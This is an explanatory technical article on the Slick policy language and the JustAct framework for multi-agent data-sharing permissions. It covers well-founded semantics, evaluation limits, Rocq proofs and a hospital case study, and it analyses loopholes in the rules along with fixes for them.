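As in Datalog, names that start with a capital letter are variables, but a Slick variable can stand for a fact of any shape. The rule `some vote if Agent votes` applies whether the voter is a single name or a pair such as `(hospital bob)`. Datalog would need a separate rule for each shape. However, Slick has no types that would catch a mistake. If Amy writes `amy trust bob`, the evaluator accepts it as a fact, and the rule above does not match it.

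Conditions can also compare facts. `same { X Y Z }` holds if all the facts in the braces are identical, and `diff { X Y Z }` holds if no two of them are. With more than two facts, `not same` and `diff` can give different results. If X and Y are both Amy and Z is Bob, `not same` holds because Bob differs from the others, but `diff` fails because Amy appears twice.

Each rule must also be safe, meaning that every variable in its conclusion occurs in at least one condition that is neither negated nor a comparison. Otherwise, someone could write `X is trusted.` and make infinitely many facts true. With a safe rule, the evaluator can fill in the conclusion by matching the conditions against facts it has already derived.

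Seaso was stricter and applied this requirement to every variable in the rule. The definition in *JustAct+* accepts `error if not X consents`, because the conclusion has no variables. But a rule with a variable stands for all the rules that result from replacing the variable with a fact, and there is always some fact that doesn't consent. Read literally, the rule would therefore invalidate every policy. An author who wants an error only if nobody consents needs two rules:

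```
someone consents if X consents.
error if not someone consents.
```

Only the bare string `error` makes a policy invalid. `error (no consent)` is a different fact and has no effect unless the policy contains the rule `error if error Reason`. With that rule, agents can attach a reason to each error and see at once why a policy failed.

### Evaluating contradictory rules

*JustAct+* illustrates contradiction with a policy from three contributors:

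```
amy leads if bob leads.        // from Amy
bob leads if not amy leads.    // from Bob
dan leads.                     // from Dan
```

If Amy doesn't lead, Bob's rule makes him lead, and Amy's rule then makes her lead too. If Amy does lead, Bob's rule no longer applies, and nothing supports her leading. So `amy leads` can't consistently be either true or false.

Slick handles this with the well-founded semantics (Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf, 1991), which sorts facts into true, false and unknown. The evaluator finds these values with the alternating fixpoint procedure, which evaluates the whole policy several times. Each round starts afresh and derives whatever it can, but tests `not` conditions against the result of the previous round. For example, `not amy leads` holds in round 3 if `amy leads` was missing from the result of round 2. This prevents the naive evaluator's error in the weather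 program, where the answer to a `not` test changed partway through a round.

The procedure starts from an empty result, which counts as round 0:

| Round | Does `not amy leads` hold? | Who leads in the result? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | nobody |
| 1 | yes | Amy, Bob and Dan |
| 2 | no | Dan |
| 3 | yes | Amy, Bob and Dan |
| 4 | no | Dan |

Round 4 gives the same result as round 2, so the evaluator can stop. The odd rounds can derive facts that don't belong in the result. Round 1, for example, assumes that nothing is true, so every `not` condition holds. The even rounds are stricter because they test `not` against a result that contains too much, so every fact they derive is certain.

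A fact is true if the last strict result contains it, unknown if only the last generous result contains it, and false if neither does. `dan leads` is therefore true, `amy leads` and `bob leads` are unknown, and everything else is false. The interpreter reports the true and unknown facts in separate lists.

An extra rule can resolve the contradiction. Adding `amy leads.` makes Amy lead in every round after the first, strict or generous, and makes it false that Bob leads. If no fact depends on its own negation, the generous and strict results end up identical and nothing is unknown. Esterhuyse reports that the choice of semantics made no difference to any policy in the thesis's main case study, so the unknown value has had little practical testing.

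### Other ways to handle contradictions

Answer-set solvers such as Clingo use the stable-model semantics. A set of facts is a stable model if evaluating the policy, with every `not` condition judged against that set, produces exactly the same set. In the example, any set that contains `amy leads` blocks Bob's rule, so evaluation produces only `dan leads`. Any set without `amy leads` produces all three facts, including `amy leads`. No set produces itself, so the policy has no stable model, and the solver can't even answer whether Dan leads.

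For a programmer who wrote all the rules, this may be acceptable, because it reveals a mistake that the programmer can correct. But Dan wrote neither of the conflicting rules. Amy and Bob may each have written theirs without seeing the other's, and each rule is harmless by itself. The well-founded semantics confines the damage to the facts that depend on the conflict. This mainly helps with accidents, since anybody who wants to ruin a shared Slick policy can simply add `error.`

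A policy can also have too many stable models:

```
a if not b.
b if not a.
```

Here `a` is true in one stable model and `b` in the other. Two auditors who each computed one model could reach opposite verdicts on the same policy. Slick makes both facts unknown, so the auditors get the same result.

If a policy has stable models, every fact that is true in Slick is true in all of them. The reverse doesn't always hold, so Esterhuyse's description of the well-founded semantics as capturing what a program's stable models have in common is slightly too strong. For example, adding `c if a` and `c if b` to the two rules above makes `c` true in both stable models but unknown in Slick, because the evaluator can't infer that one of `a` and `b` must be true and that `c` follows either way. If `c` were `error`, the policy's validity would differ between the two semantics.

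eFLINT gives every fact a true-or-false answer by testing `not` at the moment it applies a rule, and keeping the conclusion even if the condition later fails. Given `p if not p`, it makes `p` true. The answer is definite, but the only rule for `p` no longer supports it.

A language can also reject any policy in which a fact might depend on its own negation. Programs that pass this test are called stratified, and *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies* mentions several policy languages based on stratified Datalog. Software can check whether a policy is stratified from its text, and no fact is ever unknown. But when Amy and Bob write their rules separately, the software would reject whichever rule came second, although neither is wrong by itself. The check would also be crude in Slick, because a condition consisting of a single variable can match any fact.

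### Rules that never stop

Unlike the rules of plain Datalog, Slick's can build larger facts out of smaller ones, so evaluation may never end. Esterhuyse gives this example:

```
it is raining.
Fact is true if Fact.
```

The first rule makes `it is raining` true. The second then gives `(it is raining) is true`, then `((it is raining) is true) is true`, and so on without end.

Such rules are easy to write by accident. In the thesis's case study, for each fact in a message, one rule derives a further fact about who says it. Esterhuyse had to exempt the messages of the consortium, a fictitious author that stands for all the agents. Otherwise the evaluator would have derived that the consortium says something, that it says that it says this, and so on without end.

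No algorithm can determine for every Slick policy whether its evaluation would end. The designers therefore set a limit, such as 30,000 inference steps in the *JustAct+* case study. If a policy exceeds the limit, its only true fact is `error`. The thesis limited how deeply facts could be nested, for example to ten levels. It also added the fact `bound exceeded` next to `error` so that the policy's author could see what went wrong.

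The evaluator could instead keep the facts it found before reaching the limit. An earlier method that Esterhuyse adapted did something similar, ignoring facts that were nested too deeply. In a shared policy, however, Bob could then hide a breach behind a long computation, because evaluation might stop before it reached the error rule. The `not` conditions would also become unreliable, since a missing fact might have appeared a few steps later. Making the policy invalid avoids both problems, and the burden falls on the agent who wanted to use the policy.

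A time limit would be simpler but would make the result depend on the computer. Esterhuyse imagines that Amy uses a policy written in Prolog, an older logic language whose programs might not terminate, to justify processing Bob's medical data. She checks the policy successfully and acts. Three hours later, an auditor's evaluation of the same policy times out. The auditor can't tell whether the policy was invalid or Amy deliberately made it slow. A limit on steps gives the same result on fast and slow computers, provided all evaluators count steps the same way.

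The limit can also reject harmless policies because they are large. Evaluation adds one fact per step, and for each fact in a message, the prototype adds a second fact recording who says it. If a hospital listed 20,000 patients in a message, evaluation would need at least 40,000 steps, and any policy containing the message would be invalid. The agents could agree on a higher limit. A limit on nesting would accept the list, but it controls the amount of work less directly, because even shallow facts can be extremely numerous.

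Even a policy with very few true facts may run into the limit:

```
it is raining.
quiet if not noisy.
Fact is true if Fact and not quiet.
```

Nothing can make `noisy` true, so `quiet` is true and the last rule should never apply. Only two facts are true under the well-founded semantics. But `not quiet` holds in the first, generous round of the alternating fixpoint, so the last rule starts its endless series. An evaluator that follows the procedure literally would never reach the strict round that corrects this, and would reject the policy.

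### What Rocq has checked

The formal specification in Rocq represents evaluation as a function, `eval`, which takes a policy and returns a finite list of facts. A fact is true if it is in the list, and a policy is valid if `error` is not in the list. Rocq has checked proofs that validity and the safety of rules are decidable, meaning that a procedure can always determine whether a policy is valid and whether a rule is safe. The procedure for validity runs `eval` and searches the list for `error`.

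But the specification never defines `eval`. The theorems hold for any function that takes a policy and returns a finite list of facts, even one that always returns an empty list. With that function, every policy would be valid and no error rule would have any effect. The decidability proof is easy because it assumes that evaluation always ends with a finite list, which is the hard part to prove.

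The proofs therefore don't show that Slick implements the well-founded semantics correctly, that it enforces the limit on steps, or that an error rule produces `error` when its conditions hold. They also don't cover the parser, which turns the text of a policy into rules. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen write in *JustAct+* that defining some useful version of `eval` would not be difficult, but describing exactly what the Rust program does is harder. They intend to do this later. Until then, confidence in the evaluator has to come from the Rust code.

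Esterhuyse proved that every Seaso program has exactly one finite result, which the evaluator reaches in finitely many steps. The proof relies on Seaso's types, so it doesn't carry over to Slick.

### When `error` is unknown

*JustAct+* treats unknown facts like false ones, because neither is true. This is cautious for a fact such as `bob reads data1`, because a policy that leaves it unknown gives Bob no basis for reading the data. It is less cautious for `error`, because a policy that leaves `error` unknown is still valid.

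Suppose Amy contributes the first of these lines and Bob the second:

```
error if bob reads data1 and not amy consents.
bob reads data1.
```

Nothing makes `amy consents` true, so `error` is true and the policy is invalid. Bob now adds:

```
amy consents if not amy consents.
```

The example is invented, but the result follows from the published definitions:

1. In round 1, `not amy consents` holds. The result contains `bob reads data1`, `amy consents` and `error`.
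2. In round 2, `not amy consents` fails, because round 1 produced `amy consents`. The result contains only `bob reads data1`.
3. Round 3 gives the same result as round 1, and round 4 the same as round 2, so evaluation ends.

`bob reads data1` is true, while `amy consents` and `error` are unknown. Since `error` is not true, the policy is valid. Bob has evaded Amy's rule without obtaining or even asserting her consent.

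This is also a counterexample to Esterhuyse's claim that the true facts of a valid policy satisfy every rule. If unknown counts as false, both conditions of Amy's rule hold, but its conclusion does not.

Amy can't solve the problem by adding a rule that detects unknown consent, since Slick has no condition that tests for unknown facts. A check of the text would help, as with Seaso's seals, because Bob's extra line has Amy's consent as its conclusion. But an error rule against impersonation can fail in the same way as Amy's original rule. In the prototype, Amy could require the fact `amy says (amy consents)`, and the agents' shared agreement contains an error rule against forging such facts. Bob could then write:

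```
amy says (amy consents) if not amy says (amy consents).
```

The forged fact is unknown, and so is the record that Bob asserted it. The rule against forgery depends on that record, so it only makes `error` unknown.

The interpreter's function `is_valid` determines whether Bob's trick works in the released software. *JustAct+* prints the function's signature but not its code. The function has access to both the true and the unknown facts, so it could reject a policy in which `error` is unknown. However, Esterhuyse says the interpreter tests whether `error` is true, and that test would accept Bob's policy. Running the three lines through the interpreter would show whether the trick works.

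The fix is to require `error` to be false, so that a policy is invalid if `error` is true or unknown. Bob's policy would then be invalid. More generally, any valid policy that contains Amy's rule and makes `bob reads data1` true would also have to make `amy consents` true, because `error` is true or unknown whenever the reading is true and the consent is false or unknown.

The change would need little work because the interpreter already lists the unknown facts and would only have to look for `error` in that list too. In Rocq, the designers could keep their definition of validity and define `eval` so that it also returns `error` when `error` is unknown.

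The stricter test would reject some policies that are merely unclear. If the hospital added `error if amy leads and dan leads` to the earlier example, the contradiction about Amy would make `error` unknown and the policy invalid. Without such a rule, the example would remain valid, so contradictions that have no bearing on `error` would still do no harm. Nor would the change give anybody a new veto, since every contributor can already write `error.`

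An interpreter could also report the uncertainty as a separate outcome. Bruns and Huth do this in their framework for combining access-control policies, where the possible outcomes of a request are grant, deny, conflict and unspecified. A Slick interpreter could similarly report that a policy's validity is undetermined, and the agents could then ask its authors to resolve the contradiction. But an auditor who has to decide whether Bob was allowed to read data1 eventually needs a yes or a no, so the agents would still have to agree beforehand on how to treat an undetermined policy.

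## How does a peer's rule come to bear on an action?

A peer's rule affects an action only if the action's own policy contains that rule. In JustAct, an agent who wants to act assembles a policy for that action from various agents' messages. Agents no longer take turns extending one shared policy. The action is not permitted if the assembled policy makes `error` true. Amy's error rule can therefore stop Bob only if something makes him include it.

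### From a message to an action

A message consists of an author and a policy. It becomes a statement when its author issues it, and any agent who then receives a copy may use it. A statement has no effect by itself. If Bob issues the message `bob reads data1.`, he has only supplied a statement that can be used later, and has not opened the file or broken a rule.

To act, Bob picks one message, which should be an agreement, as the action's basis and adds any others he needs. The software adds one more in Bob's name, with the rule `actor bob.` Together these messages are the action's payload. The software extracts a policy from each message, combines the policies and evaluates them as one Slick policy.

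Some of the facts that a policy makes true are effects, which connect the policy to real events. In the prototype, an effect is any fact of the form `Agent reads Data` or `Agent writes Data`. Once Bob has taken an action whose policy makes `bob reads data1` true, he can request data1 from the shared data store by citing that action. The store's software checks that Bob took the action and that it has this effect. It doesn't check that the action was permitted, which is a matter for auditors.

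The agent named in an effect need not be the one who acts. If Bob takes an action whose policy makes `dan reads data1` true, Dan can use it to read data1.

### Rules that carry their author's name

During extraction, the software gives every rule a second conclusion that records who wrote it. Suppose Amy's message contains the rule `error if bob reads data1.` The extracted policy is:

```
error if bob reads data1.
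amy says error if bob reads data1.
```

Bob's message `bob reads data1.` likewise yields `bob says (bob reads data1)` in addition to the original fact. Other agents' rules can then depend on where a conclusion came from. For example, the condition `amy says (bob may read data1)` holds only if one of Amy's rules leads to this permission. Bob can't satisfy it by asserting the permission himself.

Amy need not have had Bob in mind. She might issue this rule:

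```
Person may read data1 if hospital says (Person is trusted).
```

If the payload also contains the hospital's statement that Bob is trusted, `amy says (bob may read data1)` is true, although Amy has never mentioned him. A `says` fact therefore shows whose rule produced a conclusion, but the rule's author may not have considered the particular case. Agents can use this to delegate decisions to one another.

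Extraction doesn't prevent forgery by itself. Bob can write `amy says (bob may read data1).` in a message of his own. But the software labels this rule too, which produces `bob says (amy says (bob may read data1))`. One `says` inside another reveals the forgery, and an error rule can exclude it. Bob also can't remove the message that names him as the actor. He could try to confuse matters by adding `actor dan.`, but a rule against having two different actors would make the policy invalid. The agents have to put both of these rules into their agreement, because the software only supplies the labels. (Bob could still exploit unknown facts to get around the rule against forgery, unless the agents adopt the stricter validity test.)

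In earlier versions of the framework, the software set the limits on what an agent could assert. In the 2024 paper, *JustAct*, certain facts had to begin with the name of the message's author, much like the naming convention in Datalog. If Anton wrote that the administrator authorised him, the software added `error` to the policy extracted from his message. Agents can now set these limits in the agreement and change them later.

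In Esterhuyse's thesis, the labels identified the message as well as its author. A hospital could authorise a computation as described in a particular message, without also approving inputs that somebody added in another message. The current version has no message identifiers, so authors have to describe precisely what they are authorising.

### The three tests of permission

An action is permitted if it passes three tests:

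1. **Valid:** `error` is not true in the policy extracted from the payload.
2. **Sourced:** every message in the payload is a statement, so its author has issued it.
3. **Based:** the action's basis is one of the current agreements.

The following agreement is invented, but the results follow from the published definitions. Its author is the consortium, which stands for all the agents:

```
data1 concerns amy.
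error if Person reads Data and Data concerns Subject
    and not Subject says (Person may read Data).
error if Sayer says (Agent says Fact).
error if actor X and actor Y and diff { X Y }.
```

Amy has issued the statement `bob may read data1.`, and Bob has issued `bob reads data1.` Bob now takes an action with the agreement as its basis and adds both statements. The payload has four messages, including one that names him as the actor.

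Evaluation makes eight facts true. Four come from the messages: data1 concerns Amy, Bob may read data1, Bob reads data1, and Bob is the actor. The other four record who says each of these. The first error rule could apply to Bob, data1 and Amy, but its last condition fails because `amy says (bob may read data1)` is true. No other error rule applies, because no `says` is nested inside another and there is only one actor. `error` is therefore not true, and the action is valid. It is also sourced, since all four messages have been issued by their authors, and based, since the agreement is current. Bob's action is permitted, and its effect is that he reads data1.

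If Amy hasn't issued her statement, Bob might try several things:

| What Bob does without Amy's statement | Valid? | Sourced? | Based? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | no | yes | yes |
| States `bob may read data1.` himself | no | yes | yes |
| States `amy says (bob may read data1).` himself | no | yes | yes |
| Makes up a message with Amy as its author | yes | no | yes |
| Uses his own statement as the basis and leaves out the agreement | yes | yes | no |

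In the first two cases, the consent rule produces `error` because no rule of Amy's gives Bob permission. In the third, the consent rule no longer applies, but the rule against forgery does. The made-up message would satisfy both rules, so only the requirement that Amy has issued it stops Bob from using it. In a system spread over several computers, Amy would sign her statements cryptographically, and the others would ignore any message in her name without her signature. In the last case, the policy is valid because the payload contains no error rules.

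An agent can block permission for an action by withholding a message that the action needs. The agents can also block it collectively through the agreement, which every permitted action has to include. The action may still be physically possible, but the framework calls an agent well-behaved only if all its actions are permitted.

### Why later statements can't undo permission

Bob has read data1 with Amy's consent. An hour later, Dan issues this statement:

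```
error if bob reads data1.
```

Dan's later rule doesn't affect whether Bob's action is permitted, because the rule isn't in the action's payload. The payload is part of the action and doesn't change afterwards, and the action's validity depends only on the payload. The rule would have been just as irrelevant if Dan had issued it an hour before Bob acted.

The action also remains sourced. Agents can add statements and actions to the system's history, but nothing can remove them. Agents may delete their own copies of messages to save space, but the messages still count as stated. So if every message in Bob's payload was a statement when he acted, they will all remain statements.

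Only the result of the test concerning the agreement can change, because agents can replace their agreements. This and the observations above prove the framework's central theorem: if an action is permitted now and its basis is still an agreement at some later time, the action is permitted then too. Rocq has checked the proof. Permission also doesn't depend on whether other agents behave well, since a payload contains messages and not other agents' actions.

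Auditors can sometimes reason backwards as well. If Bob's payload contains a message that its author still hasn't issued, the author hadn't issued it when Bob acted either, so Bob misbehaved. But an auditor who checks a week later and finds that every message is now a statement can't conclude that Bob behaved correctly, because Amy might have issued her consent a day after he used it.

The prototype rules this out by letting agents act only with messages they already hold, and they can't hold a message before its author has stated it. Rocq has also checked a theorem that all actions in the system are sourced. But the specification counts every message in a past action's payload as stated, so the theorem would hold even if a payload included a forged message. The protection comes from the restriction on acting, and a distributed version would also need signatures and some evidence of when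 authors issued their statements.

### What a new agreement changes

Suppose the agents replace their agreement with one that requires the hospital's approval in addition to Amy's. Bob's earlier reading was permitted when it happened, and he remains well-behaved. If he repeats the same action after the change, it fails because its basis is no longer an agreement. He has to base the action on the new agreement, and his policy is then invalid until he adds the hospital's approval. A new agreement can also relax the requirements. In one *JustAct* example, Bob may not delete a data set until Amy confirms, but the agents later drop that rule, and he can then delete it without her confirmation.

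To judge an old action, an auditor needs to know which agreements were current when it happened. In the 2024 paper, each action had a time, and agreements applied at particular times. Esterhuyse's thesis attached a time to the agreement and counted "current" as a fourth test of permission, the only one an action could later fail. The latest version has only three tests and no times in its definitions, so the action alone doesn't show whether Bob used an agreement before or after the others had replaced it. The prototype's log of all events shows the order. Agents without such a log would have to record changes of agreement in some other way that everyone accepts.

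### Why auditors reach the same verdict

The procedure that decides whether an action is permitted takes only the action and the state of the system as input, so the result doesn't depend on who runs it. Two auditors with the same payload extract the same policy, and Slick gives them the same true facts. They also need the same record of agreements, which the framework assumes all agents share. Bob can therefore run the check before he acts and rely on later auditors to confirm the result.

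Nobody needs to know all the statements in the system for this. Bob needs Amy's consent but not the cancer clinic's confidential list of everyone who has consented. Amy's consent also needn't become public. In *JustAct*'s demonstration, Dan publicly states that he accesses the scans of a patient, Caterina, but keeps private the messages that justify this because they reveal that she is a patient. Auditors with special permission can still check them. Everyone else knows that Dan acted but has to trust the auditors' verdict.

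This arrangement leaves most of the work to the actor. An auditor evaluates only one policy and doesn't have to search for a suitable agreement, because the action names its basis. Bob, however, has to find a permitted payload. He can start from the effect he wants, see which error rule would apply, identify the missing fact and ask its author for a statement. That is easy in the example, but with many authors and conditional rules, the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Bob also has to keep the messages he used in case of an audit, though he may forget the others.

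### What the actor can leave out

Bob's permission is secure because he can choose his payload, but this also lets him avoid other people's rules. Amy could issue `error if bob reads data1.` long before Bob acts and send it to everyone. If the agreement doesn't require her permission, Bob can leave her message out of his payload, and his action is still permitted. In a shared policy, the same rule would have prevented him from adding his line.

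In the demonstration in *JustAct*, the agreement makes the administrator an owner of any data that somebody accesses, and requires the authorisation of every owner. Anton, who wants to disrupt the system, states that he also owns some X-rays. His statement is valid, but nobody includes it in a payload, because they would then need his authorisation as well as the administrator's. The administrator's ownership can't be left out in the same way, because it is part of the agreement.

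This is a considerable improvement on the shared policy, which a single contributor could ruin with the line `error.`; in JustAct, that line would affect only those who chose to use it. But the framework cannot distinguish sabotage from a reasonable objection. Anton's false claim to the X-rays and Amy's sincere objection to Bob's reading are both statements that an actor would rather leave out.

To read data1 with permission, Bob needs an agreement. The software adds his name as the actor, and the policy has to make `bob reads data1` true for the action to have the effect he wants. Bob therefore can't escape an error rule in the agreement that depends only on these facts. Somebody has to give him a reason to include any other rule or fact.

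### Three ways to make a rule count

**The agents can put the rule in the agreement.** Every permitted action then includes the rule, and the actor can't select some of the agreement's rules and omit the rest, because a message is indivisible. If several agreements are current, the actor needs only one of them, so a rule missing from any of them is optional in practice. The agents also have to accept the agreement jointly and track changes to it, which is too cumbersome for every patient's personal wishes. Everyone can read the agreement, so it is a poor place for confidential rules. The framework leaves open how the agents negotiate an agreement and who may change it.

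**Bundle the rule with something the actor needs.** Amy can put her condition into the same message as her consent:

```
Person may read data1 if Person reads data1.
error if dan reads data1.
```

The first line gives everyone Amy's permission, and the second excludes Dan. Dan can't use only the first line, because he has to take the whole message or none of it. If he takes it, his reading makes `error` true, and if he doesn't, he lacks her permission.

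Amy might have written `error if actor dan.` instead. This would stop Dan from using her message in his own actions, but Bob could still take an action whose effect is that Dan reads data1. Bob would then be the actor, so Amy's rule wouldn't apply. Authors therefore have to decide whether they object to a person acting or to an effect. The agents could also add a rule to the agreement that the actor and the reader must be the same.

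Bundling a condition with a consent works only if the actor can't get what they need elsewhere. If Amy issued an unconditional consent for everyone last week, Dan can still use that message and ignore the new, conditional one. The condition also applies only to actions that use her message, so she can't restrict any action Bob takes without using it.

An agreement can require authorisation from the rule's author. The agreement about data1, for example, makes any reading invalid unless the person whom the data concerns permits it. Bob then needs a statement from Amy, and she can attach any conditions she likes to it. The agreement doesn't need to mention her conditions or her reasons, and she can refuse by staying silent. But Bob has to wait for her. If she is ill or never checks her messages, he can't act with permission, however reasonable his request.

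Authors can reduce this delay by issuing general authorisations in advance. In *JustAct*, the agreement requires the administrator's authorisation for access to some X-rays. The administrator states that Bob is authorised if two hospitals authorise him. The first hospital states that it authorises anyone the second does. The second states that it authorises anyone who accesses the X-rays, provided that Anton doesn't access them. Bob combines these three statements with the agreement and his own statement that he accesses the X-rays. The second hospital's rule applies first, then the first hospital's and finally the administrator's, so Bob's action is permitted without the administrator or either hospital considering his request individually.

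This approach differs from the others in who has to take the initiative. Amy has to get her objection into the agreement for it to count by itself, but if the agreement requires her authorisation, Bob has to ask her for it.

### Why "not" refers to the payload

The condition `not amy says (bob may read data1)` holds if nothing in the payload makes Amy's permission true. It can therefore hold even if Amy has already consented. If Bob leaves her consent out of the payload, his policy is still invalid. This is harmless because Bob has every reason to include her consent.

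The effect is quite different if the agreement relies on objections instead of permissions:

```
error if Person reads Data and Subject says (Person must not read Data).
```

Amy can issue `bob must not read data1.`, but Bob will leave it out of his payload, which then contains the rule but not the fact that would trigger it. A withdrawal of consent has the same problem. A good agreement must therefore treat missing information as a reason against the action whenever the actor might prefer to hide it.

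This is easy to overlook when a rule has several conditions. The agreement above contains the line `data1 concerns amy.` If that fact came from a separate hospital statement instead, Bob could omit the statement. Nothing in his policy would then connect data1 with Amy, so the consent rule wouldn't apply and he could read her X-rays without asking her. If data1 also concerned Eve, requiring the hospital to name at least one person wouldn't be enough, because Bob could select a statement that mentioned only Amy.

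The agents can solve this by combining the methods for making a rule count. The agreement keeps the consent rule and adds another:

```
error if Person reads Data and not hospital says (Data is documented).
```

The hospital then issues a single message about the data set:

```
data1 is documented.
data1 concerns amy.
data1 concerns eve.
```

Bob needs the first line of the hospital's message, so he has to include the other lines too, and the consent rule then requires permission from both Amy and Eve. This safeguard depends on the accuracy of the hospital's records. If the hospital later discovers that data1 also concerns a third patient and issues a corrected message, Bob can keep using the old message until the agents change the agreement.

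Positive conditions and `not` also don't depend on what agents have done in other actions. The second hospital in the example from *JustAct* gives its authorisation only if Anton doesn't access the X-rays. If Anton opened them yesterday with somebody else's authorisation, that doesn't affect Bob's action today. The condition still prevents Anton from using the hospital's authorisation himself, because his payload has to include his own access.

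Rules about combinations of actions are less effective. Amy may not mind if Bob reads data1 or data2 alone, but the two together would reveal her diagnosis. She consents to both readings in one message and adds `error if bob reads data1 and bob reads data2.` Bob can get around this rule by reading the files in two separate actions. Each policy then contains only one of the readings, so both actions are permitted. Amy would do better to consent to only one reading. The designers have left rules by which one action excludes another to future work, since the agents would need to coordinate on what has already happened.

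The framework could instead have applied `not` to every statement ever issued. Amy's objection would then count whether or not Bob included it. But Bob could never be sure that his action was permitted, because somebody might have issued an objection that hadn't reached him. An auditor who had seen the objection would contradict one who hadn't. To avoid this, all agents would need up-to-date copies of every statement, including those that reveal who is a patient.

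## What did a trial on hospital data sharing show?

The trial showed that a medical data-sharing system can run on policies that its participants write. But the published rules contain mistakes, and one would let an agent get permission to read patient records without the hospital's authorisation. The trial is the case study in *JustAct+* and reproduces an existing system called Brane. The designers replaced much of Brane's fixed behaviour with Slick policies, then ran five scenarios.

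### Brane

Brane began as software for high-performance computing. A scientist writes a script, and Brane distributes the work over many machines without the scientist having to know which machine does what. In *Exploring the Enforcement of Private, Dynamic Policies on Medical Workflow Execution* (2022), Esterhuyse, Müller and colleagues adapted it for medical data, where the machines belong to different organisations, each of which wants to control how its records are used. Their work was part of Enabling Personalised Interventions (EPI), a research project that aimed to better predict how treatments will work for individual patients.

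Brane has four main roles:

- A driver turns a scientist's script into tasks, each of which computes new data from existing data.
- The planner assigns each task to a worker.
- A checker applies an organisation's policy and decides which tasks to authorise.
- A worker carries out the authorised tasks.

Every organisation has its own checker and workers, but the planner is central. Checkers' policies are private, because even the reason for a refusal can reveal who is a patient. A hospital therefore publishes only its authorisations, so nobody can tell whether its silence means refusal or delay. Esterhuyse and colleagues point out that an attacker could still gradually reconstruct a hidden policy by sending well-chosen requests and watching which ones succeed.

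A task may not need approval from every checker. *The EPI framework* (Alsayed Kassem, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how Brane determines which organisations a task "involves". These always include the owners of its input data, and all of them must authorise the task before it starts.

In the trial, each organisation or user is a JustAct agent. The Dutch hospital St. Antonius and SURF, which provides IT services for research and education, are real participants in EPI, but their behaviour in the scenarios is invented. The three users are also invented. Amy is now a data scientist rather than a patient, Bob is a bookkeeper, and Dan tries to disrupt the system. All the agents run scripts, which the designers published with *JustAct+*. Amy's script, for example, waits for certain facts to appear in other agents' messages, then issues a prepared statement or takes an action. The agents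 decide outside the system who will do which task, so there is no separate planner.

### The initial agreement

Every scenario starts with the same agreement, written by the consortium. As in the earlier example about data1, two of its rules make a policy invalid if anyone forges a `says` fact or if the policy has two different actors. Its other rules describe how Brane works. The versions below use shorter names and omit the reason that the original attaches to each error.

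A task's name begins with its driver, so `(amy count)` is Amy's task. The name of a piece of data begins with the task that produces it, as in `((amy count) total)`. Only the driver may define a task's inputs:

```
error if Sayer says ((Driver Name) has input Data)
    and diff { Sayer Driver }.
```

If Dan states that Amy's task has another input, `Sayer` is Dan and `Driver` is Amy, so the policy is invalid. A similar rule covers outputs.

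The agreement also prevents a task from using the results of tasks that nobody has carried out:

```
error if Later executed and Later has input (Earlier Label)
    and not Earlier executed.
```

The fact `Earlier executed` comes from a message, so it shows only that somebody has announced the task, not that the computation has finished.

Reading is an effect of executing a task:

```
Worker reads Data if Task has input Data
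    and actor Worker and Worker says (Task executed).
```

Writing works the same way, and another error rule stops agents from directly asserting that they have read or written data. In the earlier example, Bob could state that he read data1, but here he has to execute a task that has the data as an input.

The most important rule requires authorisation from every agent involved in the data:

```
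error if Worker reads Data and Worker says (Task executed)
    and Task has input Data and Data involves Owner
    and not Owner says (authorise read of Data for Task by Worker).
```

Two more rules determine who is involved:

```
Data involves Owner if Owner controls Data.
(Task Label) involves Owner if Task has output Label
    and Task has input Data and Data involves Owner.
```

An agent who controls some data is involved in that data and in everything anyone computes from it. If one task calculates averages from a hospital's scans and another draws a chart of the averages, the hospital is involved in the scans, the averages and the chart. It can authorise the calculation of the averages and still refuse to let anyone read them.

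### Amy's patient count

Amy wants to know how many patients St. Antonius has. SURF provides a function that counts entries, and Amy issues a statement that defines her task:

```
(amy count) has input ((surf tools) counter).
(amy count) has input ((hospital intake) patients).
(amy count) has output total.
```

The hospital provides the patient records in another statement:

```
(hospital intake) has output patients.
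hospital controls ((hospital intake) patients).
(hospital intake) executed.
```

Dan sees this and issues his own claim, `dan controls ((hospital intake) patients).` Like Anton's claim to own the X-rays, it breaks no rule, but nobody includes it in a payload. According to the designers, others have to accept the hospital's claim because it comes in the same message as the task that provides the records.

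The records are sensitive and the count takes little work, so the hospital decides to do it itself:

```
authorise read of ((hospital intake) patients)
    for (amy count) by hospital.
(amy count) executed.
```

It then takes an action based on the agreement, with SURF's statement, Amy's and its own two. The policy has these consequences:

1. The hospital is the actor and says that Amy's task is executed. It therefore reads the counting function and the records, and writes the total.
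2. The hospital controls the records, so they involve it. The total also involves it, because Amy's task computes the total from the records.
3. The hospital has authorised its own reading of the records. The counting function needs no authorisation because nobody controls it.

`error` is therefore not true, and the action passes the other two tests of permission as well.

Amy still has to read the total. She defines a final task, `(amy finish)`, with the total as its input, and announces its execution. Her policy also includes the earlier statements, so the total involves the hospital and she needs its authorisation. The hospital decides that a bare number isn't sensitive and authorises her to read it, without having to explain why. Amy adds the authorisation to her payload, and her action is permitted.

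### How Dan could have read the records

Dan could have read the patient records by leaving the hospital's statement out of his payload. The agreement doesn't restrict who may announce that a task has been executed, so he could have stated:

```
(hospital intake) executed.
(dan peek) has input ((hospital intake) patients).
(dan peek) executed.
```

This attack is invented, but it follows from the rules in the current version of the article. Dan takes an action with only the agreement and this statement. As the driver of `(dan peek)`, he may define its input. The hospital's task counts as executed because he has said so. The hospital's claim to control the records is in the message he left out, so in his policy the records involve nobody, and the authorisation rule doesn't apply. The action is permitted, it lets Dan read the records, and any auditor would approve it.

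Esterhuyse's thesis contains an earlier version of the trial, whose agreement prevents this. Under that agreement, a task can count as executed only if it is also ready, and only its driver may declare it ready. Dan would have needed the hospital's own message about `(hospital intake)`, which includes the hospital's claim of control. The newer agreement is simpler but lacks this protection.

Amy can use a similar trick in both versions. She can announce the execution of `(amy count)` herself and omit her statement about its inputs. Nothing in her policy then connects the total with the hospital's records, so she can read the total without authorisation. This matters little for a patient count, but it would matter if the hospital had computed a list of diagnoses for her.

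The agents could stop Dan by adding a rule that derives involvement from the name of the data:

```
((Driver Name) Label) involves Driver
    if Task has input ((Driver Name) Label).
```

Dan can't read the records without naming them, so he would need the hospital's authorisation. That requirement wouldn't stop Amy, because the total is named after her task. The hospital would have to carry out sensitive computations as its own tasks, so that the results were in its name.

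### The other four scenarios

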